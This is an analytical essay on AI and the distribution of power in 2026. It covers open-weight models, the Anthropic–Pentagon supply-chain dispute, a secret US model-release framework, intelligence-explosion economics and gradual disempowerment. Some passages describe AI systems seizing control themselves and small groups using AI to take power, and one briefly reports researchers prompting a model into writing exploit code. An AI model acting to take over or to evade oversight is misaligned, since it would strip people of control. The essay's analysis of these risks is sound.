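Falling prices make capable AI available to people who own no chips. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 in three sizes. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the middle one, Terra, performed about as well as the company's previous model, GPT-5.5, at half the price.

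A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. A company can cut off a customer who reaches its model over the internet, but *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) emphasises that the company loses control of the weights once it publishes them. Early printing was similar, in that apprentices carried Gutenberg's secret from city to city and no guild could reverse its spread. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best American models by some months.

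Whether open-weight models shift power depends on how much users gain from having the newest model. A hospital that wants to summarise records may do just as well with last year's model, but an army, or a company looking for flaws in its rivals' software, may care a great deal about having the best one. Users of open models still need chips, and most of the money spent on chips goes to the same few suppliers. Open weights therefore limit what any one model developer can charge or forbid, but they do much less to weaken the owners of compute.

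AI Now also claims more broadly that AI concentrates power in the hands of those who deploy it, such as employers, banks and immigration agencies, at the expense of the people they judge. It says AI is "predominantly used on us, not by us". The "used on us" part matches what Kraemer and Dutton found in American city halls, where computers mostly served the officials who bought them. But "not by us" no longer describes language models well, since hundreds of millions of people have access to them. A tenant can use a chatbot to contest an eviction, though the landlord still decides which software screens tenants.

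### The dispute over military use

The conflict between Anthropic and the government began over contract terms. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Pentagon to require "any lawful use" in AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused on the 26th. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion, reports that Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March and that the Pentagon ordered its staff on 6 March to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

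The long deadline suggests that the Pentagon relied heavily on the product. According to Segal, Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran when the Pentagon made the designation.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two statutes. As of 8 April, a California judge was blocking a wider government ban on Anthropic's technology, but an appeals court in Washington had let the Pentagon's declaration stand for now (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026).

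The final rulings conflicted too. In August the California judge, Rita Lin, held that one designation was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. Lin noted that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it feared sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two to one. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor who openly enforces limits on its product does not pose the kind of risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

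*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. If openly stated limits on a product can justify exclusion, a company that wants government work has a strong reason to drop those limits. But the ruling may not survive. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

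### The June order and the withdrawal of two models

In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and officials began working on a response. The White House invited AI executives to the signing of an executive order in late May, then abruptly postponed it. President Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

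The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* requires agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Under another clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing.

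On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the US government directed the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that the letter did not explain the security concern in detail.

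A report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main backers, triggered the directive. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could check it. If the result is right, the directive took Fable 5 off the market while the reported capability remained available in other models.

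Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside government testers and a significant amount of compute. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce.

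### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, news broke that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI launched the model to about 20 partners the next day, and the government had to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly, as telling the government which partners were taking part, and said it should not become the long-term default. On 8 July the administration cleared a broad release.

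Critics had suspected that the action against Anthropic was revenge for the military dispute. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the action an arbitrary, after-the-fact form of licensing and doubts that the model had seriously alarmed officials. Lee (2026) argues in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the treatment of GPT-5.6 showed the government had not singled out Anthropic. The policy did reach beyond one company. But officials sent OpenAI a request before its launch, whereas they sent Anthropic an order after its model had launched, so hostility may still have influenced how harshly they acted.

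In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. The Center is a liberal think tank, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion in June. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center's article, published *The Many Open Questions* (2026) on the legal site Lawfare in October. It asks which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the campaign group Protect Democracy has sued for information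 about the framework.

The description is accurate as far as outsiders can tell. A licensing system needs someone who can refuse approval and companies that wait for it, and both existed by July. This does not mean that officials have abused the power. Conner imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner with early access to new models and excludes the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect under secret rules.

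### Why the companies complied

The government had little formal power over these releases. According to Just Security, a legal publication, the administration could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing without statutory authority. A Harvard Law Review blog essay argues that export controls were an awkward substitute. They can cover the release of sensitive technology to a foreigner inside the United States, but a model's future answers do not exist yet, and the responsible bureau has said that potential access alone does not count as release. The essay adds that an earlier rule, which the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025, would have covered model weights directly.

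The government's actual power was much greater than its formal power, largely because courts are slow. Anthropic waited more than six months for the appeals court to rule on the March designation. The June directive lasted 18 days. A frontier model may have a better successor within months, so it may be outdated by the time a company wins back the right to sell it. Cooperating with officials is usually faster than suing, even for a company that believes the law is on its side.

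The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that if a company's revenue depends on officials' approval alone, those officials can demand concessions unrelated to safety. Anthropic's promises in June were at least related to security, but the Pentagon had already tried to use its buying power to change what Claude could do.

The companies have some leverage of their own because the government cannot easily replace what they build. US private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-military AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Segal. But the Pentagon could punish Anthropic partly because OpenAI was willing to supply the Pentagon instead. If both companies had refused the same terms, the Pentagon would have been in a much weaker position.

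### The five tests for both relations

| Test | Newcomers and established companies | Government and AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | Newcomers control some of the best models, established companies own most of the chips | Companies control the models, but officials can delay a release |
| **Dependence** | Newcomers need chips, and cloud companies need large customers | Companies need officials' consent, and the military wants the models |
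| **Blocking** | Established companies absorbed newcomers through investment and cloud contracts | Strong against American companies, weak against published weights |
| **Live alternatives** | Some, through open weights and antitrust cases | Yes, including new legislation and a return to the hands-off policy |
| **Self-reproduction** | Yes so far, because revenue pays for more compute | Partly, through habit and precedent |

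The government is the clearest case of an actor with live alternatives. Trump had come to office promising to keep the state out of the industry's way. He shelved the order in May before signing it in June, and could plausibly have left it unsigned. A stricter option was a regulator that would approve models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, the order ruled this out while building the benchmark that such a regulator would need. Congress could also have passed a law. Anthropic itself wants a statute that lets the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process, and members of Congress have introduced bills, including the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

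2026 arguably meets Capoccia and Kelemen's definition of a critical juncture in the relation between the American state and the AI companies, because officials had several real options and a few people's decisions made a large difference. The result so far has been to reinforce existing power, since an already powerful government extended its authority to a new technology. Within the government, though, power moved from Congress and the courts towards the president and the security agencies.

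The case for a critical juncture among the companies is weaker. Early 2023 may have been one, but the newcomers needed huge amounts of compute, which the tech giants already owned. Antitrust law could also have created one. The Justice Department proved that Google held illegal monopolies in search and advertising, but the giants still increased their share of AI compute.

### The midterms and the future of the licensing system

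Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* found that AI did not seem to decide many votes outside some local contests. The industry's campaign groups did poorly, and groups that favoured stricter safety rules did well. This counts against the idea that AI companies can already buy the political outcomes they want, at least when opponents are also spending and much of the public is uneasy about AI. Any new law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

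Parts of the June arrangement are already self-reinforcing. Agencies now have a test and staff to run it. OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic, and each company that waits for approval makes it riskier for the next one not to. The rules are also hard to challenge because nobody outside can read them. Companies may come to prefer a stable system. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) found that some in the industry already missed the kind of regulation that President Biden had favoured. European printers came to accept licensing partly because it protected them from competitors, and large AI companies could likewise be protected by requirements that smaller ones struggle to meet.

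But the system still depends heavily on one administration's willingness to use its discretion. A president who lost interest could let it lapse without repealing anything, and a court could remove the threat of export controls. In Stinchcombe's terms, the system looks more like the effect of a constant cause than a legacy. If Congress wrote it into statute, even mainly to restrain the president, it would be far more durable.

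Open-weight models also limit the government's control over AI. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating these models. The government also has no direct authority over what developers publish in China. If officials delay American releases for long, customers can switch to Chinese models that they can run themselves, so the government has a reason to keep its reviews short.

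### A model of states, firms and researchers

*Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), anticipated much of this several years earlier. It treats AI as a strategic general-purpose technology, meaning one that has a very wide range of economic uses and also affects national security. Its model describes how the state, firms and researchers cooperate or clash over the life cycle of such a technology, depending on each group's goals, resources and constraints. The study tests the model on the American history of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography, then uses it to predict the politics of AI.

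The study predicted that the state would become more able and more willing to control AI, using tools such as export controls. It also predicted that governments would press firms to serve national defence, which fits Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. It expected other firms to sell to the state with little friction, which fits the Pentagon contract OpenAI signed within a day of the action against Anthropic. These forecasts are impressive, although export controls were a fairly natural guess given the history of aerospace and cryptography.

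The prediction that researchers would lose political influence is harder to assess. A few researchers at Amazon set off the June withdrawal with a single report, but they did not decide how the government used it. Anthropic's foreign researchers lost access to models their own company had built.

The study's prediction that legislation would constrain AI firms was less accurate, because in 2026 the pressure came mostly from the executive branch. The model also makes this difference hard to see because it treats the state as a single actor among three. In 2026, the Pentagon was trying to remove Claude from its systems, a federal judge was protecting Anthropic, and Congress had not yet decided what powers any of them should have.

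## A fast transition in which one group gets far ahead

In 2026 several AI companies had models of similar ability, and the American government could still delay a release. Both could change if AI took over the work of AI research. If a company's models designed better models, they could improve so fast that a lead of a few months became too large for rivals or a government to overcome. Researchers call this runaway improvement an intelligence explosion.

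### From automated research to dominance

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, begin by comparing how fast human and AI research effort grow. The number of human researchers grows by about 4 percent a year. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers who could do the same work, and estimate that it grows at least 25-fold a year, because models become about ten times more efficient each year and developers have about 2.5 times as much computing power to run them. This growth hardly affects total research effort while AI does only a little of the world's research, but once AI does as much as people do, the total grows almost as fast as AI's contribution.

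Growth in AI research effort may have slowed by the time it matches human effort. In the conservative scenario, training runs stop getting larger and AI does not speed up its own improvement, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year for the next decade, or about ten-million-fold in total. In the aggressive scenario, it keeps growing 25-fold a year.

They use a standard equation from growth economics to estimate what this would do to technology:

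growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^−2.4

S is research effort, A is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 means that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent −2.4 means that discoveries get harder to make as technology advances. For technology to advance ten times as fast, research effort first has to rise about 22-fold, because 22^0.75 is roughly 10. It then has to grow by 40 percent a year to keep up with the increasing difficulty, which multiplies it by another 29 over ten years. A century of progress in a decade therefore takes about 620 times as much research effort, far less than even the conservative scenario provides.

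Research also needs laboratories, materials and time. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the requirement to 10,000-fold, which is still a thousandth of the growth in their conservative scenario. But in their equation, more thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. In a footnote they credit Phil Trammell with an alternative, in which extra researchers run out of useful things to do until the next experiment finishes. They concede that their case is no longer clear under this alternative, because a ten-million-fold increase in effort makes technology advance only about 13 times as fast, even before allowing for harder discoveries.

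Faster research would also produce better robots. So far human labour has limited industry, because a factory with twice as many machines still needs people to run them. If AI and robots could do nearly all the work, factories could build more factories. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, an automated factory can copy itself in two years, and three-quarters of the factories do this while the rest make other goods. The number of factories then doubles about every two and a half years. They think the fastest doubling times could be much shorter, but growth would start more slowly because people would have to build the first robots.

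The last step is turning technology and wealth into power. A group that was far enough ahead might have weapons its rivals could not counter, or produce so much that others had to accept its terms. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that whoever controls superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could take over. They also think rapid industrial growth could shift power towards authoritarian countries, if those countries reinvested more of their output or ignored environmental rules. This step is less certain than the earlier ones because rivals could react while the leader was still building. A country with nuclear missiles can threaten a much more advanced enemy, unless the enemy can stop them.

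### How a lead in months becomes a larger gap

Suppose two companies follow the same path, but one is some months behind. If each company's AI research effort multiplies by g every year, the leader's advantage is

gap = g^(m/12)

where m is the lead in months.

| Growth per year | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2-fold** | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| **5-fold** (conservative scenario) | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 5 times |
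| **25-fold** (aggressive scenario) | 2.2 times | 5 times | 25 times |

If growth speeds up from twofold to 25-fold a year, a six-month lead grows from a modest advantage to a fivefold one. The gap widens even though the follower is still only six months behind, because the leader now grows much more in six months.

By the growth equation, a company with five times its rival's research effort makes discoveries only about 3.3 times as fast at the same level of technology. If a century of progress takes a decade, a six-month lead is worth five years of progress at the ordinary rate. At that pace, the four-year American nuclear monopoly would have lasted about five months.

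The lead, measured in months, need not grow even if each company's AI helps only that company, because the follower gets the same help a little later. It would grow if the leader had something the follower never got, such as more chips, and shrink if the follower could copy the leader's work. If the leader reached a point where further progress was very slow, a follower six months behind would catch up in about six months. So to keep its advantage, the leader has to turn it into something more lasting, such as control of a government or of the chip supply, before the others catch up.

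### Why a small group could seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group, rather than a whole country or company, take control. Anyone who tries to seize power today needs the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, officials and technicians. Any of them can refuse, as German army units did in 1918, or warn others. AI that could do these people's work would remove much of this obstacle. The group might also have exclusive access to the best AI systems. Nobody else could then plan, fight or break into computers as well, and others might not even be able to find out what the group was doing.

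The danger is greatest when AI can replace soldiers and one group has the best AI. If everyone has it, opponents can use it to defend themselves. If the group still needs thousands of people to carry out its orders, those people can stop it.

A head of government who used AI to ignore courts and elections would be reinforcing existing power, even if this ended a democracy. So would a leading AI company that used its position to dominate the economy. If such a company took over the government, the classification would depend on whether we look at the company, which was already powerful, or the state, where elected officials would have lost control to people who had never governed it. A seizure by outsiders, such as a rebel faction that stole a model, would be a reset if it lasted.

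Outsiders would find this much harder. The people with early access to the best systems are mostly company executives, their senior researchers and the officials who work with them. A president also commands the army and the police from the start. A rapid transition therefore favours people who are already near the top, unless security is so poor that an outsider can steal the systems.

AI systems could also take control themselves, a reset that would leave no human group in power. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano, an AI researcher, thinks there is a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. This is one expert's judgement about what AI will be able to do, not an estimate of how likely anyone is to attempt an overthrow.

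### Evidence on the pace of progress in 2026

The most direct evidence on automated research comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. A METR team studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. According to a summary of the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

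The estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the tests, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

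In November, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, its record of pretraining loss on its own code (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before the later training that turns it into an assistant. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

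This does not mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. In the same record, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 was a far better model, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement.

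Some of the acceleration may also be a one-off. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released a model in about March 2026 that combined two years of human research and used spare computing power. If so, the loss fell quickly because OpenAI was catching up on delayed work.

The blogger nostalgebraist raises a similar doubt about Anthropic in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic was getting the same benefit from reasoning models later, in which case AI assistance explains much less of its speedup than METR thinks. This objection is serious because each company sped up only once, whereas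 an acceleration driven by AI doing research should continue. The next year or two of data will help settle the question.

AI also does worse on ordinary research than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts of the length of tasks AI can complete 80 percent of the time with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Task length is measured by how long a person would take. Extrapolating from test results gave task lengths that were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Tests usually have clear answers, but much real research consists of deciding what to try next.

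A large acceleration also depends on whether AI can keep improving without more chips. Xerox's first successful office copier, released in 1959, presumably helped the company's engineers develop the next one, but copiers did not then improve faster and faster. To keep accelerating, AI has to get at least twice as good each time research effort doubles. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the odds of this at roughly even.

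Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. In a November 2026 discussion, Patel asked him and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project whether better software alone could produce an explosion (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil gave this a 10 to 20 percent chance within three years, and his median date for AI that can automate all work was 2040. Kokotajlo put the chance of an explosion above 50 percent, and thought AI was slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. In February, before the recent evidence, a simple model described in METR's *Notes* had predicted 99 percent automation of AI research in about 2032.

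There is good evidence that AI progress is speeding up, but much weaker evidence that this will turn into an explosion. Still, even Erdil's lower figure is high enough to justify governments planning for one.

### What could stop the leader from pulling away

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop an explosion. Anthropic roughly doubled its pace without faster growth in compute, which counts against compute already being a strict limit, because under such a limit more research labour should have made little difference. But the limit could still appear later, and some new methods may work only in very large training runs. Davidson calls an explosion "far from inevitable", but expects that if AI fully automates AI research, progress will become two to three times as fast even without one. By the formula for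 leads, that speed-up would give a leader a useful advantage but probably not a decisive one.

Chips and energy also limit how quickly a company can use its discoveries. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest training runs to reach limits on power and other inputs after growing about another 10,000-fold. A company with a brilliant design for a power station still has to build it, and its rivals can see the construction and have time to respond.

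Competitors may also be close behind. OpenAI overtook the other companies after its acceleration in 2024, and Anthropic caught up after its own. Several followers together can have more chips than the leader, and they would have a strong reason to cooperate if they thought the leader was about to gain control over them. Such an alliance may be difficult in practice, because each company would have to share its secrets with competitors.

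A follower can also catch up by stealing the leader's models or research secrets, so poor security makes a monopoly less likely but a reckless race more likely. A stolen model is more immediately useful than a stolen bomb design because the thief needs only enough computing power to run it. Patel reports Christiano's view that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets, because otherwise China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, and American companies could no longer risk slowing down even if their models were becoming dangerous.

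Governments could also intervene, as the American government did in June 2026. In September it took a much lighter approach, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord as telling the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

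The June system also covers models that companies are about to release, but an intelligence explosion could happen inside a company that released nothing. Officials would need to know how the company was using its own computers. A government that took over the leading company to prevent a seizure of power would have both the best AI and an army. Intervention makes people safer only if courts, legislators or other countries can still restrain whoever intervenes.

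### Very few people with a real choice

The control test points to whoever runs the leading company and any officials who can give that person orders. Dependence on other people would fall more sharply than in any of the historical cases, at least if AI could do the work of soldiers and officials as well as researchers. An incumbent state could block a company whose chips it can seize, but would have much more trouble blocking one in another country.

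The result of the self-reproduction test would depend on the stage of the transition. During an intelligence explosion, better AI would help the leader build even better AI, which is a stronger feedback loop than any police contract or railway provided. After progress slowed, the leader would need another way to stay ahead. Whether it could keep its power for generations is a separate question.

Influential people at AI companies are discussing at least one alternative to a race, which is to move more slowly. Pachocki proposed common limits, based partly on loss, at which each company would stop until it could better understand and monitor its models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company was eager to work on shared measures and must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. Neither statement shows that a company would stop while a rival was catching up.

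An explosion lasting a year or two could easily meet Capoccia and Kelemen's definition of a critical juncture, because it would be short compared with how long its effects last, and a few people's decisions could matter enormously. The definition does not require many people to have a choice, and in Germany in January 1933 only about a dozen had one.

A fast transition would exclude most people from decisions about AI because institutions have fixed timetables. If technology advanced ten times as fast as usual, five years of ordinary progress would happen during a six-month court case like Anthropic's against the Pentagon, and twenty years of it would happen in the two years between congressional elections. A legislature could still pass an emergency law, but its members would have little time to learn what they were voting on.

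Even the few people in charge might have too little time to choose well. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at ten times its actual speed, so that it lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer an ultimatum. They quote his brother Robert, who thought a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". AI advisers could help leaders think faster, but a leader who simply accepted their advice would be leaving most of the choice to the AI.

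Competition could remove the choice. If the head of every leading company believed a rival would go ahead anyway, each might continue despite preferring to stop, and replacing any one of them would change little. The explosion would then be very rapid but not a critical juncture.

If one group got far ahead quickly, the important choices would come before the transition, while companies and governments can still agree on security, on who gets access to the best models and on how to share power. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some such agreements are feasible only before an intelligence explosion begins. Nobody yet knows who will be ahead, so a company or country that fears coming second has a reason to accept limits on the winner, but it loses that reason once it is confident of winning.

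## A transition in which machines replace workers, soldiers and officials

Most people could lose their political influence even if no company or country ever got far ahead of the others. Governments have always needed large numbers of people to produce goods, pay taxes, fight and run offices. This need has given people bargaining power, as it did for western European peasants when labour was scarce after the Black Death. If machines did nearly all of this work, most citizens could lose that power without any coup or constitutional change.

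### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this transition could happen through a long series of ordinary decisions to use AI. They think economies and governments serve people fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because they cannot run without people. That dependence gives those in charge a reason to keep the population educated and willing to cooperate. The influence it gives people is easy to overlook because no society has been without it. In the United States, labour has received about 60 percent of output for more than a century, and consumer spending equals about 70 percent of output.

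Competition could push firms and governments to replace people with AI. A firm that has a person check every decision may lose to a rival that lets AI decide, and a government that relies on human soldiers and officials may fall behind one that does not. Young people have less reason to train for work they expect AI to take over, which speeds up the replacement. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, wages are a poor warning sign, because workers could be doing well until shortly before they lost most of their bargaining power.

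A government that got most of its revenue from AI profits would have less reason to pay for schools. Automated police and soldiers would replace people who might refuse an order. AI could also draft laws and help judge cases, until few citizens could understand the laws or the rulings. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and even what existing laws meant.

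Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to give everyone an income would only shift the problem to the state, because people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying against the tax. In the milder outcome the paper describes, people live comfortably but decide very little. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many struggle to afford necessities.

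The argument that people would lose bargaining power if machines replaced them is convincing, but its account of what would follow is less so. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they have a great deal of influence in most democracies because they vote and because younger people expect to grow old. So people can do well without being economically useful if their votes still count, though it is harder to say whether votes would count once machines had replaced soldiers and officials as well as workers.

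### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), but they focus more on the people at the top. They argue that states and large companies look after ordinary people because those people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten a ruler's hold on power through elections or revolt.

AI that could do nearly any job would remove the first reason. Companies would not need to hire people, and states would get their money by taxing the companies that owned or used the AI. Drago and Laine argue that the government would no longer gain anything by funding schools, even if some parents still wanted human teachers for their children. A state that taxed its AI companies heavily to support everyone else might also fall behind states that did not.

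Drago and Laine compare this with the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A ruler who can sell oil does not need a skilled population to tax. They expect the effect of AI to be stronger, because oil eventually runs out and an oil state still needs people to guard the wells and staff the ministries.

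### What oil did to democracy

The evidence on oil is more mixed than the comparison suggests. Michael Ross examined 113 states between 1971 and 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil states differ from others in many ways, and that some were dictatorships before they found oil. They followed countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and found no sign that relying more on resources made a country less democratic in the long run.

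Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reexamined the same data in 2014 and found that oil did harm democracy after the 1970s. By then many governments had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies and were collecting most of the profits. If they are right, the harm depends on whether the money reaches the ruler. The profits from AI currently go mostly to private companies, so countries with large AI industries would resemble oil states much more closely if their governments took over those companies or came to depend on taxing them.

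The effects of resource wealth also vary widely between countries. Torvik (2009), in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, contrasts Nigeria and Venezuela with Norway and Botswana, and finds this variation more interesting than the average effect. Norway gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil and has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a public fund. But it had been a stable democracy since 1905, and had competent officials and a critical press well before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

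Pressures other than democracy have also made rulers share wealth. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both autocracies, and both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who make this comparison, attribute such differences to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan faced an armed rebellion in the south, which gave him good reason to buy support.

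Drago and Laine doubt that this would work with AI. A ruler who shares out of fear can stop once the fear has passed, and AI surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless. Their objection is reasonable, but it makes their case depend less on where a state gets its money than on whether people can still vote or rebel. The Democratic Republic of Congo, another of their examples, is weaker evidence than they suggest. They stress its $24 trillion of untapped minerals, but a ruler earns nothing from minerals still in the ground, and the country has also suffered long wars.

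The small Gulf monarchies may be a better guide to a society whose citizens do little of the work. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners without political rights make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and hold most of the jobs. Citizens receive generous benefits but have little say in government. This looks much like the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, although a ruler can more easily afford such benefits for a few hundred thousand citizens than for hundreds of millions.

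### If revolt became hopeless

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model of the vote, a rich elite shares power to prevent a revolt. The model shows what could happen if that threat went away. In the earlier example, the elite's promise to pay 10 whenever revolt threatened was worth 19 to the poor if the threat returned in one later year out of ten. The elite makes the cheapest offer that is at least as good for the poor as a revolt.

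| What a revolt is worth to the poor | What the elite offers |
|---|---|
| 50 | The vote |
| 20 | The vote |
| 15 | About 7.9 in each year when revolt threatens |
| 5 | About 2.6 in each year when revolt threatens |
| 0 | Nothing |

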